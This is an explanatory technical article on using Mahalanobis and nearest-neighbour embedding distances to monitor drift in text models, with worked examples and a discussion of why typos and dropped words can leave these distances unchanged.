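# Mahalanobis and Nearest-Neighbour Distance as Drift Signals, and Why They Can Miss Noisy Text

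## What are drift, token noise and distance to the training data?

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the inputs that reach a deployed machine-learning model. Drift monitoring checks whether those inputs still resemble the model's training data. A text model turns each text into a vector, called its embedding, so one way to look for drift is to measure how far new embeddings lie from those of a reference set, which can be the training texts or another trusted collection. Two measures are standard. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean of the reference embeddings, with each direction scaled by how much those embeddings vary along it. The KNN distance is the distance to the k-th nearest reference embedding. A large distance serves as a warning. But texts full of typos or missing words can have normal distances, or even smaller ones than clean text, depending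 on the model, the kind of damage and the reference data.

The method appeals to operators because the labels they would need to count the model's mistakes are scarce after deployment. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, and 15 of them reported missing ground truth as an obstacle. Labels may arrive late or never, or corrective action may remove them. For example, when a spam filter deletes a message that nobody has read, nobody learns whether the deletion was right. The text and its embedding, however, are available immediately for every input.

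### From a message to an embedding

A customer writes "change my flight to Friday" to an assistant that handles flight bookings. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of these common words is one token. The model then computes a vector for each token. Real token vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, and each vector also depends on the surrounding tokens. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses two invented numbers per token and ignores the surrounding tokens: change (2, 0), my (0, 2), flight (4, 1), to (0, 2), Friday (4, 0).

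Pooling combines these five vectors into one. Averaging them gives (2, 1), which is the embedding of the message. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used a film-review classifier that worked in almost exactly this way, with the average of 50-number word vectors as its input. Current models compute token vectors in much more complex ways, but many systems still average them at the end.

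If the customer mistypes "change" as "chnage", which isn't in the vocabulary, the tokenizer splits it into fragments, say "ch", "na" and "ge", with the vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The message then has seven tokens instead of five, and its average moves to (1, 1). If the customer instead leaves out the word "flight", the four remaining tokens average (1.5, 1). A message on a new topic, "can I have a meal voucher", might have an average of (−1, 3). How unusual each message looks depends on where the reference set lies. The table gives the straight-line distance from each average to the centre of two possible reference sets.

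| Message | Embedding | Distance to a centre at (4, 1) | Distance to a centre at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| change my flight to Friday | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| chnage my flight to Friday | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| change my to Friday | (1.5, 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| can I have a meal voucher | (−1, 3) | 5.4 | 2.8 |

When the centre is at (4, 1), both damaged messages are farther from it than the clean one. They are closer than the clean one if the centre is at (1, 1), and the message with the typo is exactly at the centre. The new topic is farthest away in both cases. The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about real encoders, but the example shows that a typo can move an embedding a considerable distance without moving it away from the training data.

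One damaged word also affects a short text more than a long one. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) lists an average length of 8 for CLINC, a collection of short requests in 150 classes, and 20 for a set of product reviews.

### Kinds of noise and kinds of shift

Character noise is the random substitution, deletion, insertion or swapping of characters, as in "chnage". It includes typos and scanning errors. Token noise is the random dropping, replacing or reordering of whole words or tokens, such as the missing "flight".

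Researchers usually distinguish token noise from a change of subject. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) treat a text's representation as having two parts: semantic features, which correlate with the label, and background features, whose distribution does not depend on the label. A semantic shift changes the semantic features. Their example is a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers, a class absent from its training data. A non-semantic shift, or background shift, changes style, source or surface form but not the task's labels. For example, book reviews contain much the same words of praise as film reviews, but with "book" in place of "movie". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the two shifts often occur together, and they classify each case by whichever is more prominent.

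Token noise is usually a non-semantic shift, but it can change the meaning of a text. Removing "please" from a request doesn't change the correct response, but "do not cancel my flight" means the opposite without "not". An experiment with token noise therefore needs some check that the labels are still correct after the noise is added.

### Unusual input, changed stream, wrong answer

Discussions of monitoring often merge three questions: whether an input is unusual, whether the stream of inputs has changed, and whether the model is now wrong more often. A distance gives direct evidence about whether an input is unusual. With enough inputs, distances also give evidence about whether the stream has changed, but they give evidence about the model's error rate only under further assumptions.

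An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input that comes from a different distribution than the reference set; an in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same one. Neither definition mentions distance. A rare but legitimate request can fall in a sparse region of the training data and score high without any drift. An OOD input can also score low. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so their embeddings overlapped heavily. A random dog image had a higher Mahalanobis distance than a random ID image only 53.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Li and colleagues conclude that distance in a classifier's feature space is the wrong quantity for detecting OOD inputs. That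 is a strong claim to base on image classifiers, but the mechanism does not depend on images, because a distance computed on an embedding cannot reflect a difference that the embedding leaves out.

Incoming data can drift without making a model less accurate. *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Ge and Yamagishi, 2025) measured how far synthetic speech from 12 text-to-speech systems, released over eight years, lay from a reference set. Speech from the newer systems tended to lie farther away, but the largest of the paper's three deepfake detectors had an error rate of 0% on all 12 systems.

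Older results on text also suggest that how easily a shift can be detected is a poor guide to how much it harms accuracy. Arora and colleagues used the small models of 2021 to score texts by perplexity, a language model's measure of how improbable a text is. When a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews was applied to business reviews, perplexity ranked a new text above a familiar one 98.7% of the time, yet the classifier's accuracy rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.4%. In another pair of datasets, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, perplexity ranked the new text higher 94.6% of the time, and accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%.

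Finally, a model can get worse even when the distribution of its inputs, P(X), stays the same, because the relation P(Y | X) between inputs and correct labels can change. Statisticians call this concept drift. If the airline moves flight changes to another department, the old routing becomes wrong, though customers write the same sentences and their embeddings do not change. Galileo, a vendor of monitoring software, acknowledges in its documentation that detecting concept drift without labels is intractable. Distances can only detect covariate shift, a change in P(X).

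### One score or a window of scores

Drift is a property of many inputs, so the distance score of a single input can't establish it. Suppose an operator sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances within the reference set. If nothing has changed, about 5% of ordinary messages will exceed it, or 50 a day for a service that handles 1,000 messages a day. Those 50 alerts aren't evidence of drift, but a rise to 150 a day would be, even if no single message looked unusual.

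Drift monitors compare two groups of inputs. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one buffer holds reference inputs from normal conditions and another holds the most recent *n* inputs, all unlabelled. DataEval is a software library mainly for image data, and its documentation, *Distribution Shift*, describes a nearest-neighbour monitor that computes each new input's average distance to its ten nearest reference neighbours. A rank test then checks whether these distances tend to be larger than the distances among the reference inputs. Averaging over a batch can hide a handful of bizarre inputs among hundreds of ordinary ones, so the library also offers scores for single inputs.

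A one-sided test that looks only for larger distances raises no alarm when a batch lies unusually close to the reference set. With the centre at (1, 1) in the example above, a whole day of misspelt messages could pass the test. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by not using per-input distances. They build a histogram of every embedding dimension, compare it with the same histogram for the reference data, and add up the differences, so a move in either direction counts. But the resulting number describes a whole test set and doesn't show which recording to inspect.

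### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers evaluate a score by applying it to known ID and OOD inputs. They usually summarize the results with the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, which is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance. In a small example, 20 clean (ID) messages have distances 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and four messages on new topics (OOD) have distances 4.5, 25, 30 and 35. There are 80 pairs of one new-topic and one clean message. The new-topic message at 4.5 scores higher than four clean ones, and the other three each score higher than all 20, so 64 pairs are correctly ordered and the AUROC is 64/80 = 0.80.

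If we replace the four with misspelt messages at 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 7.5, only 16 pairs are in the expected order, and the AUROC is 0.20. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, so the abnormal inputs tend to score as more normal than the clean ones. The score still carries information, since flipping its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.80. But the operator would have to know beforehand that the abnormal inputs were misspelt, because the same flip would ruin the detection of new topics.

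FPR95 is the error rate on one class when the threshold accepts 95% of the other, but papers differ on which class is which. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) sets the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass and reports the share of OOD inputs that also pass. In the new-topic example, that threshold is just above 19, one of the four OOD inputs passes, and FPR95 is 25%. Arora and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs that trigger false alarms. With only four OOD inputs, that means catching all of them, so the threshold is just below 4.5, 16 of the 20 clean messages trigger an alarm, and the same scores give an FPR95 of 80%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers cite one another's work while switching between the two conventions without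 saying so. Swapping the classes does not change the AUROC as long as the sign of the score also switches.

Neither number measures how well a deployed alarm would work, because the alarm needs one fixed threshold for every input. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) set the threshold of the image detector ODIN so that it flagged 5% of ordinary images. At that threshold, ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from one foreign dataset and 50.9% from another, although its AUROC on the second was fairly high, at 0.899.

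### Distances in use

Monitors of this kind exist as products and as prototypes. Galileo flags a text when the cosine distance (based on the angle between vectors) from its embedding to the k-th nearest training embedding exceeds the 95th percentile of the training set's own distances. It is hard to establish how widely operators rely on such scores. Naveed and colleagues found that comparing embeddings gets less attention than simpler checks on features and predictions. Of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring method or tool of any kind, 45 report no formal evaluation and nine report an evaluation in live production.

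The most detailed recent example is in speech. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) monitor a trained detector without changing it. They compute two Mahalanobis distances from each recording's embedding, one to the genuine speech in the training data and one to the fake speech. As before, "close" means within the 95th percentile of the training distances. If a recording is close to only one of the two groups, it counts as familiar and the system accepts the detector's classification. If it is close to both or far from both, it goes to a human reviewer.

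The tests covered four detectors and three datasets, all offline. One detector, trained on a 2024 collection of fake speech, accepted 59.43% of the fakes in a 2019 collection as genuine. The monitor reduced this to 0.15%, but it did so by sending 99.7% of all recordings to review, which is close to switching the detector off. Even on test data from the detector's own benchmark, 78.0% of recordings triggered alerts, partly because the genuine speech differed from the genuine speech in training.

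The results for another of the four detectors give a stronger reason to doubt that alerts measure error. When it moved from its own benchmark to the newer one, its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally frequent) rose from 1.37% to 17.47%, while its alert rate went from 21.0% to 20.3%. Prokeš and colleagues also found that alerts depend heavily on how the spread of the reference embeddings is estimated. For one detector, a different estimate cut the alert rate on the same recordings from 49.3% to 23.2%.

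## How are the two distances computed?

The estimate of spread can change the alert rate that much because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and the reference embeddings have their mean at (0, 0). Their variance is 4 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.1, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated. One new embedding lies 1 unit from the mean along the first dimension, and another lies 0.3 units from it along the second.

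| Move from the mean | Euclidean distance | Standard deviations | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in the wide direction | 1 | 0.5 | 1²/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.3 in the narrow direction | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3²/0.01 = 9 |

The first embedding is more unusual than the second by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. It is less unusual by Mahalanobis distance, because reference embeddings often lie half a standard deviation from the mean but rarely lie three standard deviations from it.

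### The Mahalanobis score

Real embeddings have correlated dimensions, so a list of variances isn't enough. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of every dimension and the covariance of every pair. For an embedding z and a mean μ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z − μ is the vector from the mean to the embedding, ᵀ turns that column of numbers into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, also write it in a form that is easier to read. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. Each direction has its own variance, the eigenvalue λ. The squared distance is the sum, over all directions, of the squared move along the direction divided by its λ. This is the calculation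 in the table, repeated for hundreds of directions.

When the reference texts have class labels, the procedure is:

1. Compute the embedding of every reference text.
2. Average the embeddings of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from each embedding the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all these differences together.
4. Invert Σ.
5. For a new text, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest one as the score.

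The last step takes the minimum because a normal text has to resemble only one class. A baggage complaint should be close to other baggage complaints, however far it is from flight changes. The classes share a covariance matrix because estimating a separate one for each would require far more data. With 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, each matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. Papers usually leave out the square root, which doesn't affect the ranking. Many also put a minus sign in front, so that a high score means a normal input.

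Without labels, the operator computes one mean and one covariance matrix from all the reference embeddings. This suits a monitor that has only texts, but the mean can fall between classes, where there are no reference texts, and the gaps between classes count as ordinary variation. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) compared this score with one that uses class means. The reference data was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the OOD inputs came from CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten other classes. The label-free score had an AUROC of 52.88%, close to chance, while the score with class means reached about 75%.

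### Shrinking the covariance

The matrix cannot always be inverted. If there are fewer reference texts than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, and computing the score would mean dividing by zero. Even with more texts, the smallest variances tend to be underestimated, and dividing by them magnifies the error. Janiak and colleagues note that in practice they regularise the matrix, which means altering it slightly so that it has an inverse.

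Shrinkage is a common way to do this. It replaces Σ with the blend (1 − α)Σ + αvI, where v is the average variance over all dimensions, I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. The blend raises the small variances and lowers the large ones. In the two-dimensional example v is 2.005, so even α = 0.01 triples the narrow variance to about 0.03, and the score of the narrow move falls from 9 to 3.0. With α = 0.1 it falls to 0.43, while the score of the wide move rises only from 0.25 to 0.26. At α = 1 the ranking is the same as for Euclidean distance. Because α determines how much the narrow directions count, two monitors that both use "the Mahalanobis distance" but with different values of α can rank the same texts differently.

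### What Lee and colleagues claimed in 2018

The Mahalanobis distance dates from 1936. Its use on the embeddings of neural classifiers goes back largely to *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018), which justifies it with a link to the softmax classifier, the standard final layer that turns an embedding into class probabilities. If the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and all classes have the same covariance, then the correct class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. Lee and colleagues infer that the embeddings of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian too, but the proof does not establish this converse.

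All their tests used images. They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and reported that their method beat ODIN, the strongest earlier detector, in every case. But the method also adjusted the pixels of each test image to reduce its distance before scoring it, and combined the distances from several layers of the network. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers as the OOD images and a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the full method detected 96.4% of the OOD images and ODIN detected 86.6%. The plain distance, without the two additions, detected 54.5%, and it is the closest of the three to what a simple text monitor computes, because text has no pixels to adjust.

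Lee and colleagues tuned these additions on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD source that they then tested. An operator watching for unknown drift has no such sample, so Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with adversarial images, which are ID images with small deliberate changes that mislead the classifier. They claim that the method still performs well. This was true in many of their tests, but in others the detection rate fell sharply. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, it dropped from 91.9% to 41.9%.

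### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues tried to fix the method's weakness on near-OOD inputs, which resemble the reference data in meaning. An example is a request that the airline's assistant doesn't support but that sounds much like the ones it does. They attribute the weakness to the sum over directions. If only a few directions distinguish new classes from old ones, the terms from the other directions can outweigh the informative terms.

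They illustrated this with simulated data in 1,024 dimensions. Two ID classes are centred at −1 and +1 in the first dimension and at 0 in all the others, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. The OOD inputs are centred at −3 and +3 in the first dimension and otherwise follow the same distribution. An OOD input therefore lies about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first dimension, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. But ordinary variation in each dimension adds 1 on average to the squared distance of any input, so ID squared distances average about 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. With that much spread, the two groups overlap despite the difference of 64, and the AUROC was 83.13%, even though the first dimension alone separates them perfectly.

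The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance from the first:

RMD_c(z) = MD_c(z) − MD₀(z)

MD_c is the squared distance to class c, as before. MD₀ is the squared distance to a background distribution, which uses the mean and covariance of all the reference embeddings, regardless of label. The score is again the smallest value over the classes. In the 1,023 uninformative dimensions, the class and background distributions are nearly identical, so their terms cancel. In the first dimension, the background is much wider than either class because it covers both. The calculated average score is about 0 for ID inputs and 56 for OOD inputs, and the AUROC in the simulation rose to 100%.

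The subtraction also cancels any real abnormality in the directions that the classes share. It requires at least two classes, because with only one, the class and the background are the same distribution and every input scores zero.

Ren and colleagues also tested text, using BERT, a 2018 language model, and short requests from the CLINC dataset. The OOD inputs were requests that fit none of the known classes. Before fine-tuning, switching from the plain to the relative distance raised the pre-trained model's AUROC from 75.48% to 91.98%. After fine-tuning on the labelled requests, the two distances scored almost the same, 97.92% for the plain and 97.62% for the relative. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features. Fine-tuning can't always do this, because a fine-tuned model of the same type still had an AUROC of only 55.87% on DNA sequences with the plain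 distance, compared with 72.04% with the relative one.

Recent image studies have found much the same. Janiak and colleagues report that the relative distance helped most with models that had not been fine-tuned on the reference data. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports an average AUROC of only 68.8% for the plain distance on near-OOD images. In its review of earlier work, *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the relative distance still relies on statistical assumptions that often don't carry over to other datasets, and that it weakens in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate.

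### The deep KNN score

The nearest-neighbour method keeps the reference embeddings themselves instead of summarising them with means and a covariance. The standard version comes from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*:

1. Compute the embedding of every reference text and divide it by its own length, so that every vector has length 1.
2. Store all these vectors.
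3. Embed and normalise each new text in the same way.
4. Compute its Euclidean distance to the stored vectors and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
5. Use the k-th distance in the list as the score.

For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Euclidean distance therefore gives the same ranking as the cosine distance that Galileo uses.

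Normalisation matters because a network often gives OOD inputs shorter vectors than ID inputs. Suppose two ID embeddings of length 10 are 60° apart, and an OOD embedding of length 2 is 80° from one of them. The ID embeddings are 10 units apart, but the OOD embedding is only 9.85 units from that one, so it looks slightly more normal. After normalisation, the distances are 1.00 and 1.29, so the OOD embedding is correctly the farther one. In a test by Sun and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, normalisation cut the FPR95 (here the share of OOD images that pass) by 61 percentage points. However, normalisation also makes the score ignore any abnormality that shows only in a vector's length.

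### The choice of k and the cost

With a small k, a few stray reference texts can make similar strays look normal. Suppose the reference set has five unit vectors in a plane, at angles of 0°, 10°, 20°, 30° and 90°, and the one at 90° is a garbled message included by mistake. A new garbled message at 88° is 0.03 from its nearest neighbour, and an ordinary message at 14° is 0.07 from its own, so with k = 1 the garbled message looks more normal. With k = 2, the garbled message scores 0.97 and the ordinary one 0.10, because the garbled message's second-nearest neighbour is at 30°.

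A large k causes the opposite problem by giving high scores to legitimate messages on rare topics. If the reference set contains 30 messages about travelling with pets and k is 50, the fiftieth neighbour of any new message on that subject must be about something else.

Sun and colleagues chose k from ten candidates between 1 and 5,000, settling on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These values don't amount to a general rule, but the best k shrank in proportion when they kept only part of the reference set, and was 10 with 1% of the ImageNet images. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, used the average cosine distance to the K nearest neighbours, again on images. Their results mostly changed little between K = 5 and K = 100, with the largest drops about four percentage points of AUROC. Sun and colleagues found that averaging performed about as well as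 taking the k-th distance.

The method's main drawback is the storage and search it requires. A million reference embeddings with 768 dimensions take about 3 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and an exact search needs 768 million multiplications for every new text. A Mahalanobis monitor with 150 classes stores only one matrix and 150 means, about 3 megabytes in total. To make the search manageable, approximate search software can find near neighbours without comparing the new text with every reference embedding, and a random sample can replace the full reference set. When Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet embeddings, the FPR95 of their best version rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%. However, a sample that small could omit a rare topic entirely, and an average over large image collections wouldn't reveal the omission.

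### What Sun and colleagues claimed in 2022

Sun and colleagues said their paper was the first to show that nearest-neighbour distance works well for OOD detection with deep networks. They also claimed that it beats the Mahalanobis distance because it doesn't assume Gaussian classes. Like the 2018 tests, theirs used only images.

On CIFAR-10, with the same ordinary classifier for both scores, KNN had an average FPR95 of 29.15% and the Mahalanobis distance had 37.94%. The Mahalanobis distance still did better on three of the five OOD datasets, including one of house numbers, where its FPR95 was 9.24% and KNN's was 27.97%. Its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two datasets, both collections of scenes.

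The gap was wider on ImageNet, where KNN had an average AUROC of 84.37% and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 55.47%. On two of the four OOD datasets, the Mahalanobis distance scored about 42%, which is worse than chance. The paper's headline result, a reduction in FPR95 of 24.77 percentage points, comes from another comparison, in which both scores used a network with contrastive training. Such training pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, which favours a method that relies on close neighbours. Sun and colleagues write that simply taking nearest-neighbour distances from a standard classifier doesn't perform well.

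The advantage hasn't appeared on newer image models. Janiak and colleagues compared the scores on 12 of them, using ImageNet as the reference set and five OOD datasets. The average FPR95 was 40.1% for KNN and 37.2% for the plain Mahalanobis distance, which did better on nine of the 12 models. Neither paper supports a general ranking of the two distances, and neither tested text.

### What each score assumes

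The Mahalanobis score with class means assumes one Gaussian per class, all with the same covariance. The label-free version assumes a single Gaussian for all embeddings. Sun and colleagues tested each class's embeddings for normality and rejected the Gaussian assumption at the 5% level. With thousands of embeddings, such a test can reject because of small departures from normality, so the score can still be useful if distance from the mean tracks how rare an embedding is.

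KNN assumes no particular shape, but it needs a reference set dense enough for neighbours to be informative. We can see this in the two-dimensional example, using plain distances without normalisation and k = 5. With 1,000 Gaussian reference points, the fifth neighbour is typically about 0.05 away after the wide move of 1 and about 0.18 away after the narrow move of 0.3. KNN therefore ranks the narrow move as more unusual, as the Mahalanobis distance does, but without estimating covariance. With only ten reference points, the typical distances are about 1.4 and 1.3, so the wide move ranks as more unusual. The fifth neighbour is now so far away in the wide direction that the narrow move adds little to the distance. Even a large reference set can be sparse in an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, though less so when the texts vary mainly along a few directions.

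### Setting the threshold

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe the usual rule for the Mahalanobis distance, which is to fix the threshold so that 95% of an ID validation set passes. Sun and colleagues use the same rule for KNN. No OOD examples are necessary:

1. Set aside some clean reference texts, and don't use them for the means, the covariance or the stored neighbours.
2. Score these held-out texts.
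3. Sort the scores and take the 95th percentile as the threshold. With 200 texts, that is the 190th smallest score.
4. Flag every new text whose distance exceeds it.

If the data were Gaussian, we could calculate the threshold from theory. In two dimensions, the 95th percentile of the squared Mahalanobis distance is 5.99, so the move in the narrow direction (squared distance 9) would raise an alarm and the move in the wide direction (0.25) wouldn't. Real embeddings aren't Gaussian, so measuring the percentile from the data is safer.

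The threshold has to be set on held-out texts because the reference texts have artificially small distances when the mean and covariance are estimated from them. For the label-free score without shrinkage, with 2,000 reference texts and 768 dimensions, the average squared distance of the reference texts is exactly 768, whatever the data look like. For new texts from the same distribution, the expected average is about 1,249 if that distribution is Gaussian. A threshold set on the reference texts would therefore flag nearly every new message, even without drift. With 20,000 reference texts, the expected average for new texts falls to about 799, so the problem is smaller but still present. KNN has a cruder version of this problem because each stored text is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. Excluding that match removes the zero, but if the encoder was trained on the same texts, their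 embeddings may still cluster more tightly than those of new texts.

The number of held-out texts limits how precisely the operator knows the false-alarm rate. With 200 texts, the true rate behind a nominal 5% could easily be between 2% and 8%. With 2,000, it is probably between 4% and 6%. For the service with 1,000 messages a day, the smaller sample means the expected number of false alarms could be from 20 to 80 a day, which is too wide a range for the operator to recognise a rise.

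## What does noise do to a text's embedding?

Tokenizing the text, computing token vectors, and pooling them can each amplify or reduce the effect of noise, so the number of typos in a message is a poor predictor of how far its embedding moves.

### From one typo to several wrong tokens

The model stores a separate starting vector for every entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so entries with similar spelling can have unrelated vectors. *TokSuite* (2025), which examines how the choice of tokenizer affects language models, lists what three tokenizers do when someone types "doctro" instead of "doctor".

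| Tokenizer | Tokens for "doctor" | Tokens for "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | doctor | doc, tro |
| Comma | do, ctor | doc, tro |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |

In every row, the misspelt word shares no token with the correct one, although both contain the same six letters. For the misspelling, the model starts from vectors that it learned from other words containing the same tokens. Related words can also share no tokens when both are spelt correctly. *Beyond Subtokens* (2026) gives the example of BERT's tokenizer, which keeps "quality" whole but cuts "qualification" into "qual", "ifi" and "cation".

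A dropped word disturbs the tokens much less, because the other words keep their tokens and starting vectors.

The damage from a typo also depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* reports that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers that use smaller pieces split the clean and the damaged word more consistently. Counting tokens would barely reveal this damage. In *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), 110 prompts with one misspelt word each had, on average, only 1.08 times as many GPT-2 tokens as the correct versions.

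Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, used five tokenizers to compare how much removing words and replacing characters change a text's token sequence. They counted the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the clean sequence into the damaged one, then divided by the length of the clean sequence. Removing 10% of the words gave values from 0.09 to 0.11. Replacing 10% of the characters with random ones gave 0.66 to 0.86, or 6 to 10 times as much. At higher noise rates, the ratio falls towards 4.

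This comparison exaggerates how much worse a single typo is than a single missing word. When each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of at least one error, so character noise affects about four times as many words as dropping words at the same rate. One changed character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for one dropped word. The placement of the errors matters too. When Tao and colleagues concentrated the same share of wrong characters in runs of 12, the value fell from 0.73 to 0.36. A smudge that ruins one word of a scanned page therefore changes fewer tokens than the same number of wrong characters scattered across the page.

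### What the damage costs

Tao and colleagues also tested what noise does to the finished embeddings. They used nine English embedding models with 23 to 335 million parameters. The main test was STS-B, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. A model does well if the pairs with the most similar embeddings are also the pairs that people rated most similar. The researchers damaged the sentences at 13 noise levels, from none to 50%, and fitted a curve to the share of the clean score that remained:

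score at noise rate ε / clean score ≈ e^(−kε)

The decay rate k summarises how quickly a model loses its score.

| Noise | Decay rate k of the nine models | Score remaining at 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped words | 1.41–1.57 | 87–89% |
| Random characters | 5.68–8.70 | 51–63% |

With k = 1.5, the score halves when 46% of the words are missing. With the rates for character noise, it halves when 8–12% of the characters are wrong. A search test with noise only in the query showed the same pattern. At 10% noise, the models kept 92–97% of their search quality when words were missing and 56–77% when characters were wrong.

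The nine models also behaved almost identically when words were missing, but not when characters were wrong. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizers, which break up the same misspelt word in different ways. As evidence, they note that models with the same tokenizer responded more alike, but such models often share other design features. Their experiment with CANINE, a model that reads single characters instead of larger tokens, is more convincing. They gave CANINE and three ordinary models the same training, then replaced 10% of the characters. CANINE kept 70% of its score and the others kept 49–55%. Since CANINE still lost 30%, broken tokens can explain only part of the damage.

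Another limitation of counting changed tokens is that it ignores the type of edit. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that changed the same number of tokens, removing a word moved the embedding about three times as far as misspelling one. This is probably because the model can partly recover a misspelt word's meaning from the remaining fragments and context.

A lower STS-B score means that the noise has changed the embeddings' positions relative to one another. It doesn't show whether they have moved away from the training data, because none of these scores measures distance to a reference set. A decay rate of 8 is therefore not evidence that a Mahalanobis or KNN monitor would detect the typos.

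### Training that removes surface differences

Most embedding models today go through contrastive training, which for text pulls the embeddings of paired sentences with related meanings together and pushes those of unrelated sentences apart. Differences in wording that don't affect the meaning work against this goal, so training tends to remove them from the embedding.

Tao and colleagues measured the effect on eight pretrained encoders, including BERT and the encoder half of T5. Before contrastive training, their decay rates for missing words ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. After all eight were trained in the same way on 50,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, the rates ranged from 1.41 to 1.57, so every encoder had become less sensitive to missing words. The spread between the models' curves (standard deviation divided by mean) fell proportionally less for character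 noise, from 29.7% to 13.0%, than for missing words, from 14.3% to 2.8%.

Developers can also train for robustness to typos directly. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues replaced half of the training pairs with pairs of a clean sentence and its misspelt copy. The decay rate for character noise fell from 8.4 to 6.2, and the score remaining at 10% noise rose from 52% to 59%. This training helps a search engine find the right documents for misspelt queries more often, but a drift monitor that uses the same embeddings has a smaller shift to detect, because the training has pulled the embedding of the noisy text towards that of the clean one.

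Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, provide more direct evidence that such encoders respond weakly to small amounts of damage. SOL is a distance between two collections of texts, designed to evaluate text generators. It doesn't pool. Each text remains a cloud of token vectors, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a random direction and project every token vector onto it, so that each text becomes a list of numbers.
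2. Sort each list and reduce it to one number with a random set of weights.
3. Compare the distribution of these numbers in one collection with their distribution in the other.
4. Repeat with many directions and weights, and average the results.

Kornhardt and colleagues took two separate sets of 5,000 web documents and shuffled a share of the words in one set. They then divided the squared distance between the sets by its value when both were clean. With 1% of the words shuffled, the ratio was 1.459 for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model. For three contrastively trained encoders, it was 1.022 (GTE), 1.026 (BGE) and 1.064 (E5). A rise of 2% would be easy to miss, though these encoders did respond to heavier corruption. The ratios also depend on how far apart two clean collections lie in each model, since a large clean distance makes the same absolute increase look small.

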